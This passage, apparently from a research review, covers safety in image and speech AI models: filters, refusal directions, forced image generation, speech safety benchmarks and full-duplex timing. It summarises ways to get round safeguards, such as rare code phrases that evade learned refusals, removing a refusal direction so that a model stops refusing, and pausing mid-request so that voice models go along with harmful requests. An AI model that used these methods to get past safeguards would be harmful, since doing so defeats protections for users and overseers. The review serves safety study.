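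Filters work best on harm that is visible. In OpenAI's results for GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, only 10.4% of the sexual prompts led to a safe picture, but the filters blocked 99.4% of the rest. Of the prompts about violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, 86.9% led to a safe picture, and the filters blocked only about 78% of the rest. *FVH-Bench* pointed to the same weakness, since most of its harmful pictures looked ordinary and generators rarely refused to make them.

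OpenAI has tried to make its image filters for dangerous biology as good as its text filters. An expert on biological weapons found that a few of Images 2.0's infographics were accurate enough that they might help a novice. OpenAI then wrote a version of its biological policy for images and tested the monitor on 772 pictures, where it was about as accurate as the equivalent text filters. OpenAI also reviews conversations for biological misuse afterwards and may suspend accounts, though by then the user may already have the picture.

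Google publishes less about its stages. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) lists measures that range from filtering the training data to reinforcement learning and "safety filtering" in the product, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026) repeats the list. Neither card gives a block rate for any stage. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* reports that Google took the blunter step of restricting the model's ability to change what people say in a video while the company worked out how to release that feature safely.

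### Checks on an unfinished picture

A filter on the finished picture acts only after the generator has done all its work. A method published in October 2026 can stop the generator much earlier. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, took advantage of the way diffusion models follow prompts. At each step, the generator runs its network once with the prompt and once without it, and uses the difference to push the picture towards the prompt. This is called classifier-free guidance. The same difference can be measured inside the network:

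D_t = H_t(with prompt) − H_t(without prompt)

Li and colleagues measured what the prompt adds to the activations in one block of the network at steps 5, 10 and 15 of the 50 used to generate an image. They summarized this contribution by the mean and typical size of each channel, then trained a linear classifier on the summaries from 144 examples of a forbidden subject and 256 harmless ones. If the classifier's score after step 15 is too high, the software stops generating the image. Otherwise, generation continues unchanged.

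Li and colleagues tested this method on five image generators, with prompts for nudity and violence. At a threshold that stopped 5% of harmless prompts, the method caught 92% to 96% of the unsafe ones, depending on the generator. The three filters that used only the prompt each caught 43% or less on average. For the requests it stopped, the method cut generation time by more than 60%.

The comparison probably exaggerates the weakness of prompt filters. Some of the test prompts were written to defeat them, and OpenAI's prompt check caught 77.2% of bad pictures in a different test. A false alarm rate of 5% would be far too high for a large service. At the 4 billion images a week OpenAI reports, it would wrongly stop up to 200 million pictures a week, so a developer would need a stricter threshold for blocking and would catch fewer bad ones.

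The method needs a separate classifier for each generator and each subject, and Li and colleagues tested it only on subjects visible in the picture. It might do much worse on a forged medical record. All five generators were also pure image models. Janus-Pro and BAGEL use classifier-free guidance too, according to the settings Lee and colleagues list, so the same difference can be measured in them, but it is unclear whether it would be as informative.

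### Models that can't decline to draw

A model that generates text and image tokens in one stream could respond to the knife request with text or an image. After the request, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, including the one that starts an image. Refusal training can make "Sorry" more likely than that token.

OpenAI's launch page for GPT-4o's image generation hints at this advantage. A sample picture on the page shows a whiteboard with a proposal for one model for text, pixels and sound, which lists a "unified post-training stack" among the benefits. Models learn to refuse during post-training. However, OpenAI's addendum describes image generation as a tool that the chat model calls, with filters before and after it.

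Janus-Pro also generates pictures token by token, but its software doesn't leave the choice of form to the model. When the user wants a picture, the software itself adds the marker that opens one. It then has the model generate exactly 576 image tokens, one for each cell of a 24-by-24 grid. In a model with a single vocabulary, forcing image mode like this amounts to replacing the model's probabilities p with

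p_forced(x) = p(x) / Σ p(v) if x is an image token, and 0 if x is a word

where the sum runs over all image tokens v. The probability of "Sorry" is zero however well the model has learned to refuse. The most that training can do is make the model draw something harmless, if what it learned about harmful text carries over to image tokens at all.

A separate image decoder, like OmniGen2's, can't produce words. The part that reads the prompt could refuse the request, but only if the software lets it answer before the decoder starts.

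These limits help explain why all eight open models that Peng and colleagues asked for images refused none of the requests, even though Janus-Pro refused about 40% of the text requests. BAGEL also refused no editing requests, and 50.2% of its edits were unsafe given the user's aim. Peng and colleagues attribute the lack of refusals to the "decoupled generation pipeline" of open models, which they say makes refusal structurally difficult. That fits models with a separate decoder, but Janus-Pro generates images with the same language model that writes its text, so forced image mode is a better explanation for its results.

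The zeros partly reflect the scoring. Peng and colleagues had their judge model label pictures only "safe" or "unsafe", with no label for refusals. If a model had refused by drawing a blank page or a stop sign, the judge would presumably have labelled the picture safe. But they did record refusals by Gemini in the same test, so they must have had some way to count them, perhaps when no picture came back.

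Developers could fix part of this without retraining the model. The software could first let the model respond to the request in text, and switch to image mode only if the model doesn't decline. This would probably stop some harmful requests to Janus-Pro, but far from all, because it often fails to refuse in text. It would also block harmless image requests that the model refuses in text, much as the chat model did in OpenAI's tests.

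### Words for text, filters for pictures

Commercial products do refuse image requests, but apparently in a different way from text requests. Lee and colleagues classed a refusal by GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 as model-level if the first 20 characters of the output contained a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I apologize", and as system-level if the request returned an error or nothing.

GPT-5 refused more often than Gemini in all seven tasks. Most of GPT-5's refusals to generate text were model-level, while most of Gemini's were system-level. All refusals to generate images were system-level for both products. Lee and colleagues suspect that the developers put additional filters around image generation.

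Most of GPT-5's harmless results were refusals, not harmless answers. Its safety with pictures in this test therefore depended heavily on filters, while its safety with text came mainly from the model. A developer can improve either mechanism without changing the other, which could partly explain why GPT-5's unsafe rates for text and pictures are so far apart.

The result for images seems to conflict with OpenAI's addendum, which describes the chat model as the first line of defense in both ChatGPT and the API. Lee and colleagues used the API, and their image requests may have reached an image generator without first passing through a chat model. If so, ChatGPT users would see more refusals in words than the test suggests. OpenAI may also have changed the system between GPT-4o and GPT-5.

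A model may also be able to decline in words but not do so. Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3.1 Flash Image describes responses that contain both text and images. Lee and colleagues tested its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, on pictures and found no model-level refusals.

### Context, explanations and released weights

The man with the knife request revealed his motive in the conversation, so the chat model is best placed to refuse. If a filter receives only the final prompt, a bloodstained knife on a doormat could be for the cover of a crime novel. OpenAI trained the monitor for Images 2.5 to reason about the intent behind a prompt. According to the card, it checks all text and images provided to the image generation tool, which might not include what the user said earlier. A check on the finished picture can catch gore that neither the user nor the prompt mentioned.

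The stage at which a request is refused also affects what the user learns. A chat model can explain which part of the request is a problem and offer an alternative, such as a knife without the blood. A user who gets only an error message, or nothing, may not be able to tell a policy decision from a false alarm or a technical fault. This matters most for harmless requests, like the neutral prompts that Nano Banana 2 rejected in *IMPLICIT-Bench*. A developer could attach a standard explanation to each filter, but if a filter returns only a score, the user still can't be told why it blocked that particular request.

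When a developer releases a model's weights, refusals learned in training come with them, but filters don't. Lee and colleagues found no sign of a working filter in any of the open models they tested. Someone who downloads Janus-Pro therefore gets a model that sometimes refuses to write harmful text but has no safeguard against generating harmful images.

According to OpenAI's figures for Images 2.0, filtering in standard mode reduced the share of forbidden pictures from 22.0% to 0.87%. If the model were released without its filters, the same prompts would produce about 25 times as many. In thinking mode they would produce about eight times as many, but only if the release included the reasoning model that makes requests safer. Releasing the image generator alone would remove that protection too.

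## Whether a refusal learned in words reaches what the model draws

A model in forced image mode cannot decline in words, but switching that mode off may not be enough to make it refuse. A model trained to refuse written requests may have learned to refuse the forbidden subject itself, or only requests that use the usual words for it. In the second case, it could still draw the subject when a request avoids those words.

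There are three possible explanations when a model refuses to write about a subject but still draws it. The model may have no shared concept of the subject for text and images. It may have a shared concept that doesn't influence drawing. Or the concept may influence drawing too weakly to change the result.

### Drawing what the model can't describe

Models can often draw things they can't describe from memory. Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025), in *Modal Aphasia*, named this effect after the loss of language that can follow a brain injury. They had ChatGPT-5 reproduce nine famous film posters and, in separate conversations, describe the same posters in words. Another AI model wrote a checklist for each poster and graded both versions, and the researchers corrected the checklists by hand. The descriptions failed about 45% of the checks, and the drawings failed about 6%.

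ChatGPT-5 drew the poster for the second Harry Potter film almost perfectly, but its description of the poster gave Harry a wand instead of a sword and added Dumbledore, Snape, Draco Malfoy and a phoenix, none of which are on it.

The 45% is somewhat inflated. Whenever ChatGPT-5 invented a character, Aerni and colleagues added a check that the character was absent, and nearly all the invented characters came from the descriptions. Without those checks, the counts from one grading run give error rates of about 35% for descriptions and 5% for drawings, which is still a large gap. More seriously, ChatGPT may have used a separate image model to make the drawings, as Aerni and colleagues acknowledge.

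Their experiments on Janus-Pro and Harmon avoid this problem. They trained only the language backbone of each model, teaching it to draw 600 fictional people from their names. They then asked the models multiple-choice questions about each person's eye color, hair color, hairstyle and accessories. The pictures were right about three times as often as the answers, which were barely better than guessing.

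In another experiment, the models learned made-up words for colors, shapes, patterns and positions. They could draw combinations not in the training data, so they hadn't just memorized pictures. Janus-Pro put the shape in the right place in about 97% of its pictures, but did worse than guessing when asked what the position words meant. Its score on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so the training hadn't broken its ability to answer questions.

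The effect also appears in newer models, though some knowledge does transfer. Li, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?*, taught three models 350 invented facts that appeared only in the training pictures, such as the number on a fictional player's jersey. On average, the models' pictures were right for 31% to 61% of the facts, and their text answers were right for 9% to 20%. Guessing would get 16% of the text answers right. SenseNova-U1 drew the right number for 88% of the players but never gave it in words.

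Li, Hong and colleagues let the models, after some further training, draw a picture before answering. This raised GLM-Omni's accuracy on jersey numbers from 0% to 36%. At least some of the knowledge that had seemed missing was therefore in the model, which could use it in words after drawing the picture.

### A forbidden subject under another name

Aerni and colleagues also tested refusals, using feet as a harmless stand-in for a forbidden subject. They first trained Janus-Pro on 50 photographs so that it would draw feet when asked for "secondary balance units", a phrase with fewer than ten Google results. They then trained it to refuse 110 requests for pictures of feet, some misspelled, and to accept 110 harmless requests. The model accepted by writing a short sentence followed by the marker that opens an image, so it was free to decline.

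When asked to draw feet, the trained models refused 89% of requests that used the ordinary word but only 24% of those that used the rare phrase. They accepted every request for something else. The models still drew feet when the researchers forced them into image mode, so the training had changed the decision to draw without removing the ability.

The 24% is an average of three training runs. In two of them, the model never refused the rare phrase, so in the third it must have refused about 72% of the time. Three runs this far apart can't establish a typical rate, although in every run the model refused the rare phrase less often than the ordinary word. A developer who didn't know the phrase couldn't find out whether training had produced a model that usually refuses it or one that never does.

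The researchers also created the link between the phrase and feet themselves, using only pictures. This imitates the code words that some online forums use for forbidden material, but it doesn't show how many such links a real model has. Training another model on text stating that the phrase means feet would have helped. If that model also failed to refuse, the cause would be that refusals carry over badly to unfamiliar wording, which has little to do with pictures.

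All the refusal examples were also requests for pictures. The 89% therefore shows that a model can learn from written examples to refuse to draw something, but not whether a model that has learned not to write about a subject will also decline to draw it.

### Changing a fact in words and looking for it in pictures

A refusal learned in words has to travel from text to pictures, the opposite direction from the invented faces and jersey numbers. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, tested this direction with facts. They altered a few middle layers of a model's language backbone so that it would state, for example, that apples are blue. They then asked for a picture of an apple without mentioning its color, and a judge model checked whether the apple was blue. With one of their three editing methods, the results were:

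| Model | New fact given in text | New fact shown in picture | Shown in picture when the model reasoned in text first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis-U1 | 72.2% | 9.7% | 28.3% |
| BLIP3o-4B | 76.3% | 18.5% | 19.3% |
| OmniGen2 | 76.2% | 11.4% | 16.0% |

To find where the new facts were lost, Gao and colleagues measured how far the edit changed the vectors that the image generator receives. They used cosine distance, which is 0 when two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. In Ovis-U1, the edit alone had only a weak effect on what reached the generator, moving the average vector by 0.018. When the model first wrote out its reasoning, the distance rose to 0.154, more than eight times as far.

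Part of the gap comes from the text score, which checks only the first token of the answer to the exact sentence used for the edit. When Gao and colleagues put the edited object into a realistic scene, success in text also fell by about 70%. Some of the facts, such as who created something, are also hard to show in an image. Models learn refusals from many varied examples, so refusals may be less brittle than these edits, and the table is a poor guide to how often they would carry over to images.

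### Refusal directions

Other researchers have looked for the refusal itself inside the model. At each layer, a model represents a request as a long list of numbers, its activations. Suppose R is the set of activations for requests the model refused and A the set for requests it accepted. The refusal direction is the difference between their averages:

d = (1/|R|) · Σ h (over h in R) − (1/|A|) · Σ h (over h in A)

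If each list had only two numbers, the refused requests might average (5, 2) and the accepted ones (1, 2). The difference is (4, 0), so only the first number separates the two groups. Dividing d by its length gives a direction of length 1, written d̂. The product h · d̂ then measures how far a new request leans towards refusal, and researchers can strengthen that lean by replacing h with

h′ = h + α (h · d̂) d̂

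where α sets the strength. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues showed that removing this direction from a language model's activations stops it from refusing.

*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* computed the refusal direction from text requests and applied it while models captioned images. At first, the models' activations for harmless images leaned towards refusal about as much as those for harmful ones, apparently just because the inputs were images. The researchers corrected for this by subtracting the average activations for plain images in random colors. With this correction and a few refinements, Qwen3-VL refused 78.5% of the unsafe images, up from 14.2%, while its refusals of harmless images rose from 0.1% to 2.2%. Without the correction, another model, Molmo2, refused 99.2% of harmless images.

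This is good evidence that models represent harm similarly in text and image inputs. But it covers only inputs, so it doesn't show whether the same direction is active when a model generates an image.

A model may also have more than one refusal direction. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found one direction for refusing because the model doesn't know the answer and another for refusing because the request is unsafe. Strengthening either one increased refusals, but the size of the increase varied widely between model families.

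Directions don't always carry over between ways of generating, either. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found a direction that controlled refusals in diffusion language models but had no effect in an autoregressive one. That could be a problem for BAGEL, which is a hybrid of the two, but its two parts were trained together, so they may have more in common than two separate models.

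### Moving a safety direction into an image generator

In *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that a direction learned from text can change pictures. They collected 1,000 pairs of prompts that differ in one harmful detail, such as a man lying still on a sidewalk and a bloodied corpse lying there. They ran each pair through a language model and averaged the differences between the safe and unsafe activations to get a direction that points towards safer content.

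Image generators use different internal coordinates, so the direction needs translating. Poppi and colleagues fitted a mapping between the two models on about 27,000 harmless texts, using either a rigid mapping, which is essentially a rotation, or a regression. They then added the translated direction to the generator's encoding of the prompt. For 4,703 prompts likely to produce unsafe pictures, with Llama 3.1 as the source of the direction, the unsafe rates were:

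| Image generator | Unchanged | Random direction | Direction learned in the generator itself | Transferred by rigid mapping | Transferred by regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell | 30.7% | 28.1% | 8.5% | 3.8% | 11.0% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 28.6% | 29.9% | 9.6% | 3.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen-Image | 38.4% | 22.2% | 16.3% | 8.7% | 17.1% |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 30.4% | 17.1% | 9.1% | 0.2% | 10.5% |

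Some of the improvement comes from damage to the pictures. In Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo, even a random direction removed over 40% of the unsafe results. The 0.2% for Z-Image-Turbo is especially doubtful because the model's FID, a standard measure of how far pictures depart from a reference set, rose from 31.7 to 73.5 (lower is better).

The regression results are more convincing. In Qwen-Image, the direction transferred by regression gave a lower unsafe rate than a random direction and damaged image quality less, with an FID of 33.9 against 42.1, so it must carry information about harm.

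The experiment provides less evidence about drawing than the table might suggest, because Poppi and colleagues changed only the text encoder, the part that reads the prompt. In Qwen-Image, that encoder is itself a model that can write. They therefore transferred the direction from one text-reading network to another, and the network that draws followed the altered encoding of the prompt. The direction also separates safe from unsafe content rather than refusal from acceptance, so it makes the picture milder but never makes the generator decline. None of the four generators is a unified model, although OmniGen2 has a similar layout.

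Still, the result shows that the encoded prompt contains information about harm and that the picture changes when this information is strong enough. Without intervention, the generators drew the unsafe scenes despite this information.

### Whether a model recognizes its own unsafe output

If a model can tell that its finished picture is unsafe, it has some concept of the harm. Lee and colleagues tested this with a self-awareness score. They asked each model whether its own output was unsafe and compared the answer with the verdict of an outside judge:

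SAS = (1/N) · Σ 1[R(yⱼ) = S(yⱼ)]

Here R is the judge's verdict on output yⱼ and S is the model's own verdict. The bracket is 1 when they agree and 0 when they don't, so the score is the rate of agreement. Most leading models had high average risk ratings and scores around 60%. GPT-5 had the lowest risk but also a low score. Lee and colleagues also report cases in which a model recognized a harmful request but failed to block the unsafe output.

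A score of 60% is weak evidence of recognition. If 60% of a model's outputs are unsafe, the model can reach that score by calling everything unsafe. GPT-5's unsafe rate averages about 21% over the seven tasks, so it would have scored about 79% by calling everything safe. Its low score suggests that it flagged many outputs that the judges considered harmless, perhaps because it reacted to the harmful request instead of the output. Separate figures for how many unsafe outputs a model catches and how many harmless ones it flags would be more useful.

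Even a high score would show only that the model can recognize harm in a finished picture. BAGEL, for example, has separate parameters for drawing, which may not use what the model learned about interpreting pictures.

### Which explanation fits best

The lack of a shared concept best explains the invented faces and the planted phrase for feet, because the models had learned those links only from pictures. This explanation is much less plausible for common harmful subjects. Training data includes guns, blood and nudity in both text and captioned pictures, and a model that draws a gun when asked for one has clearly connected the word with the image. Code words and rare expressions may be exceptions.

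The evidence also doesn't fit well with a shared concept that has no influence on drawing, because some of the edited facts appeared in pictures and the safety directions changed pictures a great deal. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) notes that studies of how knowledge transfers between writing, reading images and drawing often disagree, so how strongly the concept influences drawing probably depends on the model and the subject.

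For common subjects, the evidence best fits the explanation that information about harm reaches the image generator, but usually too weakly to outweigh the request. Strengthening that information, either by adding a direction or by having the model write its reasoning first, changes what the model draws.

This applies to the concept of harm, but not necessarily to refusal. Earlier work cited in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* found that language models encode harmfulness and refusal separately. A stronger harm signal could therefore make a picture milder without making the model refuse.

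None of these studies measured a refusal direction inside a unified model while it was drawing. Janus-Pro would suit such a test because one network generates both its words and its image tokens. Researchers could compute the direction from the model's text refusals and check whether it is active when the model draws the subjects it refuses to write about. If it is active, and strengthening it makes the pictures safer than adding a random direction of the same size does, then the refusal learned in text affects drawing, but too weakly to prevent unsafe images. If it is inactive, the refusal does not carry over to drawing.

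## Spoken replies compared with the text model underneath

A safety policy seems easier to keep consistent in speech than in drawing, because a spoken reply is mostly words. A model that has learned to refuse in writing could say the same refusal aloud. Tests with plain harmful requests mostly support this, but few of them examine the spoken reply itself.

### Spoken requests and spoken replies

Most studies of speech safety use spoken requests and score a written answer or a transcript, so they measure an input gap. They show how well a model recognizes harm in speech, but very little about how safe its spoken replies are. To measure the output gap, a tester has to keep the request the same and compare a spoken answer with a written one. Some studies use speech for both the request and the answer, which is closer to how people use voice assistants but mixes the two gaps.

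Kim, Jagdagdorj and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations*, compared spoken and written replies from gpt-realtime, an OpenAI speech model. They wrote 38 conversations in which a user with a mental-health problem gradually confides in the model. The same synthetic voice spoke the user's seven turns in both conditions, so only the form of the reply differed. In the last turn, the user asked for something that could displace human help, such as a daily check-in or "be my therapist". The model agreed in 58% of the conversations when it replied aloud and 63% when it replied in text.

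That is a difference of two conversations out of 38, which could easily be chance. It came mainly from the scripts about self-harm and suicide, of which there were only eight, where the model agreed more often in writing. The study found no sign that speaking made the model less safe, but it was small enough to have missed a sizeable gap. The study also concerns emotional reliance, and a model might behave differently when someone asks it for a bomb recipe.

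### Written conversations compared with spoken ones

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) includes an early comparison in which both the prompts and the replies changed from text to speech. OpenAI converted its text safety tests to speech with a voice generator, then scored transcripts of the spoken replies. The replies were free of unsafe content in 95% of cases in text and 93% in audio, and the model avoided over-refusal in 81% of cases in text and 82% in audio. OpenAI concluded that the refusals it had trained in text carried over to speech. The scores cover only the words of the replies, because transcripts leave out tone. The synthetic voices used for the prompts also lacked the background noise and varied intonation of real users' speech.

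OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) compares GPT-Live-1 with the models behind ChatGPT's previous voice mode and includes no comparison with text. On difficult prompts from real voice conversations, the safety score rose from 0.74 to 0.97 for illicit behavior and from 0.89 to 0.96 for self-harm. It fell from 0.88 to 0.82 for emotional reliance, but that change was not statistically significant. OpenAI built this test around cases that the old models handled badly, so GPT-Live-1 would probably have scored better even if it were no safer overall.

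A voice assistant can also be less safe because of what it leaves out. In *Not the Same Protector*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four products a user's account of a fight that ended in an injury. They typed the account into each text interface 30 times, played recordings of it to each voice interface 30 times, and counted how often the replies told the user to get medical care.

| Product | Advised care, written | Advised care, spoken | Median words, written | Median words, spoken |
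|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 30 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 217 | 76 |
| Gemini | 30 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 404 | 44 |
| GPT | 30 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 118 | 113 |
| Grok | 30 of 30 | 10 of 30 | 388 | 42 |

Three of the products gave much shorter replies in speech, and a short reply has less room for advice. GPT's spoken replies were about as long as its written ones, which the researchers take as evidence that length doesn't fully explain the missing advice. But GPT's nine spoken replies without the advice had a median of 26 words, so brevity may explain why they lacked it.

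The researchers also sent the account directly to the developers' programming interfaces, bypassing the apps. Every model then advised medical care all 30 times. Three of them received the same recordings, while Claude, whose interface doesn't accept audio, received a transcript with acoustic measurements. A spoken request therefore doesn't remove the advice by itself. The cause is more likely how companies set up their voice apps, or which model answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new voice model brings GPT-5-level reasoning to real-time conversations* reports that the models behind voice modes have been significantly weaker than their text-only counterparts. OpenAI dated the GPT-Live card nine days before these tests began, so ChatGPT's spoken and written replies may well have come from different models. The study used a single story, and the gap could be larger or smaller for other emergencies.

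### Spoken requests with written answers

Much of the remaining evidence concerns spoken input. VoiceBench, a 2024 benchmark for voice assistants, included 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench that a Google voice generator read aloud. Later researchers reused this set. *MTR-DuplexBench* (2025), for example, spreads the same requests over conversations of up to ten rounds and uses GPT-4o to judge whether the model refused. The set is now too easy for some models. *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026) describes an NVIDIA speech model that refused all 520 requests after fine-tuning that included spoken safety examples.

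Early results on whether speech weakened safety were mixed. Some red-teaming in 2025 found that safeguards were weaker for audio than for text. *Audio Jailbreak* (2025), however, reports that Qwen2-Audio, DiVA, LLaMA-Omni and GPT-4o behaved about as safely with plain spoken requests as with text, and that GPT-4o was slightly stricter with audio. SpeechGPT was the least safe of the models tested. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) found that Phi-4 gave slightly more toxic answers to audio than to text, while Qwen2 showed a small difference in the opposite direction.

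The most detailed comparison is by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VoxSafeBench*. Their benchmark has 22 tasks in English and Chinese, with 26,372 items covering safety, fairness and privacy. In the first half, the risk lies in the words, and each item exists as text, as clean speech and as speech with varied speakers and backgrounds. Wang and colleagues tested eight versions of six models, and another language model judged the open-ended answers as text. These are the results for the five standard models that accepted both text and speech:

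| Model | Refused harmful requests, text | Refused, speech | Revealed credentials, text | Revealed credentials, speech | Revealed other private facts, text | Revealed other private facts, speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.5% | 92.1% | 23.9% | 77.7% | 8.0% | 37.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3% | 92.2% | 68.5% | 89.8% | 38.8% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.0% | 98.2% | 72.6% | 69.5% | 35.6% | 37.1% |
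| Kimi-Audio | 99.4% | 98.5% | 66.8% | 62.9% | 25.1% | 14.4% |
| MiMo-Audio | 93.3% | 94.3% | 81.2% | 74.9% | 45.3% | 35.3% |

The refusal rates are for English, the privacy figures are for both languages, and speech means clean speech. Refusals barely changed for the open models and rose for both Gemini models. Wang and colleagues describe credentials such as passwords and card numbers as the clear exception, but in the table only the Gemini models revealed more of them in speech than in text. The three open models revealed slightly fewer. Some of these leaks are debatable, because the requests include repeating or formatting a credential, and a user who has just dictated a card number may well want to hear it back.

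Fairness varied in a similar way. Wang and colleagues asked models to say who was more competent of two people who had identical qualifications but differed in one trait, such as gender. Gemini 3 Pro stayed neutral on 69.3% of these questions in English text and 53.2% in speech. Kimi-Audio was neutral more often in speech, at 37.2% compared with 2.1% in text. Models were often safer in speech when given jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request or wrap it in a story. Gemini 3 Flash refused 17.4% of the typed single-turn jailbreaks in English and 47.7% of the spoken ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that models prioritize helpfulness more in text and write longer, more detailed answers.

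Nearly all of that speech was synthetic. *RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) instead used recordings by volunteer researchers. Of the eight models tested, GPT-Realtime-2 had the lowest unsafe rate, at 1.1%, and Voxtral the highest, at 21.9%. But another 9.9% of GPT-Realtime-2's answers were harmless only because it had misunderstood the request. Adding audio to a text request made problematic answers more common, even when the recording contained only silence or noise. Savoldi and colleagues also reviewed the documentation of 38 speech models and found safety evaluations for only 11.

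### When the voice changes the right answer

In the second half of the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the words are harmless and the risk comes from who is speaking or where. For example, a child asks how to use a power drill, someone with slurred speech asks for directions to drive home, or a user asks about a sensitive diagnosis while other people talk nearby. The researchers first reminded every model that the speaker and background might matter. They counted a response as aware only if the model mentioned the cue from the voice or background and then warned the user or declined.

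| Cue | GPT-4o Audio | Qwen3-Omni | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro, cue also written out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child speaking | 0.0% | 0.5% | 39.5% | 85.0% |
| Angry speaker | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.3% | 32.0% |
| Slurred speech | 2.7% | 12.6% | 76.1% | 92.0% |
| Child in the background | 0.0% | 0.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% |
| Other people within earshot | 8.3% | 14.3% | 94.3% | 100.0% |

Most of these failures occur even though the model can perceive the cue. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-Omni directly whether a speaker was a child or an adult, it was right 90.0% of the time, yet it almost never acted on this. Anger is different, because Gemini 3 Pro usually failed to calm the user even when the transcript stated that he was angry. Synthetic voices don't seem to explain the results. When three adults recorded the scripts for three of the safety cues and the privacy cue, average scores changed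 by at most 3.2 percentage points.

The scoring is strict, since a model that gives a child cautious advice without mentioning her age gets no credit. It may also conflict with other rules, such as OpenAI's training of GPT-4o not to guess a speaker's intelligence, personality or appearance from the voice. A model trained this way might hesitate to tell someone that she sounds like a child, and an adult with a high voice would not welcome the remark. These results still concern input, but they show a limit of inheriting safety from text, because a model can refuse in speech everything it refuses in writing and still give a child instructions that are suitable only for an adult.

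### Why writing the reply first should help

Suppose a model first writes a reply w to a request x and then turns it into speech s. The probability of a spoken reply is then

P(s | x) = Σ P(w | x) · P(s | w, x)

where the sum runs over all possible written replies. If the speech component reads every w word for word, the spoken words are unsafe exactly as often as the written ones. Pipelines work this way, and so, more or less, do Qwen's Omni models, in which the Thinker writes and the Talker speaks.

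The argument holds only if the model writes the same replies for speech as it would for a reader, and the speech component reads them aloud accurately. The first condition fails if the developer tells the model to be brief or uses a weaker model for voice. On accuracy, the decoder in *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* gets about one word in 50 wrong. Such an error could drop a "not", but it is unlikely to turn a refusal into a set of instructions.

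A text-first model also inherits the weaknesses of its text model. In *AHELM* (2025), Qwen2.5-Omni refused only 51.1% of a set of spoken jailbreaks. If the text model produces a harmful reply, an ordinary speech generator won't block it, because it reads out whatever text it is given. *Synthetic Voices, Real Threats* (2025) found no safety mechanism in plain text-to-speech models, but GPT-4o-mini-audio, which is built on a language model, refused more than 80% of requests to read harmful texts from one dataset.

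A model that produces speech tokens without writing text first has no written refusal to read aloud, but it could still refuse if text and speech share enough of its internal processing. SpeechGPT's poor results may reflect a weak underlying language model rather than this design. GPT-4o is better evidence, and it suggests that the design doesn't have to weaken safety much. OpenAI describes it as one network for text, images and sound, and it kept nearly all of its text safety in OpenAI's own test. In *AHELM*, two versions of GPT-4o Audio refused 97.8% and 99.4% of the spoken jailbreaks, while pipelines that transcribed the speech and passed it to GPT-4o refused 97.8% to 98.9%. However, those attacks were originally aimed at GPT-4o, so OpenAI may have patched them specifically, and the comparison doesn't cover spoken answers.

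Further training is a more general risk, because even harmless audio fine-tuning can sharply raise a model's rate of unsafe replies, and speech models need a lot of audio training whether or not they write text before speaking. Training on spoken safety examples may prevent this. NVIDIA's model suggests as much with its perfect score on AdvBench, but that benchmark contains only bluntly harmful requests.

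### Answering before the request is finished

Some newer speech models are full-duplex, meaning they can listen and talk at the same time. A full-duplex model may start to answer "Could you help me draft a news piece about…" before it hears the topic. In *When Intent Arrives Late*, Xiao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes models less safe. They wrote 98 pairs of requests that begin with the same words, one ending harmlessly and the other harmfully, and inserted a pause of up to 1.5 seconds just before the two versions diverge. The table compares results with no pause to those with the longest pause.

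| Model | Started talking too early | Went along with harmful requests | Went along with harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex | 0.0% → 64.3% | 60.2% → 73.5% | 99.0% → 100.0% |
| Moshi | 4.1% → 35.7% | 31.6% → 42.9% | 61.2% → 59.2% |
| VoiceChat-11B | 0.0% → 41.8% | 3.1% → 12.2% | 76.5% → 80.6% |
| FLM-Audio | 0.0% → 96.4% | 45.9% → 18.4% | 72.4% → 37.8% |

Three models helped with more harmful requests after the pause, and about as many harmless ones as before. FLM-Audio helped with fewer of both, so it seems to have lost track of the conversation rather than become more careful. The pause quadrupled the rate at which VoiceChat-11B helped with harmful requests, but that rate was still the lowest of any model. VoiceChat-11B appears to be the same NVIDIA model that refused every AdvBench request.

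To check whether any long pause would have this effect, Xiao and colleagues took 25 of the requests and moved the pause to a point after the harmful purpose had become clear. PersonaPlex complied with 13 of them without a pause, 20 with the early pause and 15 with the late one. VoiceChat-11B complied with 1, 5 and 2. Moshi complied with 9, 12 and 11, so its increase may have little to do with early answers.

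"Went along" is a loose standard that includes asking a question in order to proceed. The judge model also read each model's text channel instead of listening to its speech, and the averages don't show whether a model helped in the same conversations where it started too early. Still, typed chat mostly avoids this risk because a user normally sends the whole message before the model begins to reply.

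In 2024, OpenAI found anecdotal evidence that GPT-4o might be less safe when interrupted while speaking. For GPT-Live, software checks both sides of the conversation as it happens. The software can steer or interrupt a reply, play a spoken safety message, show support resources in text or end the call.

### Rules about sound itself

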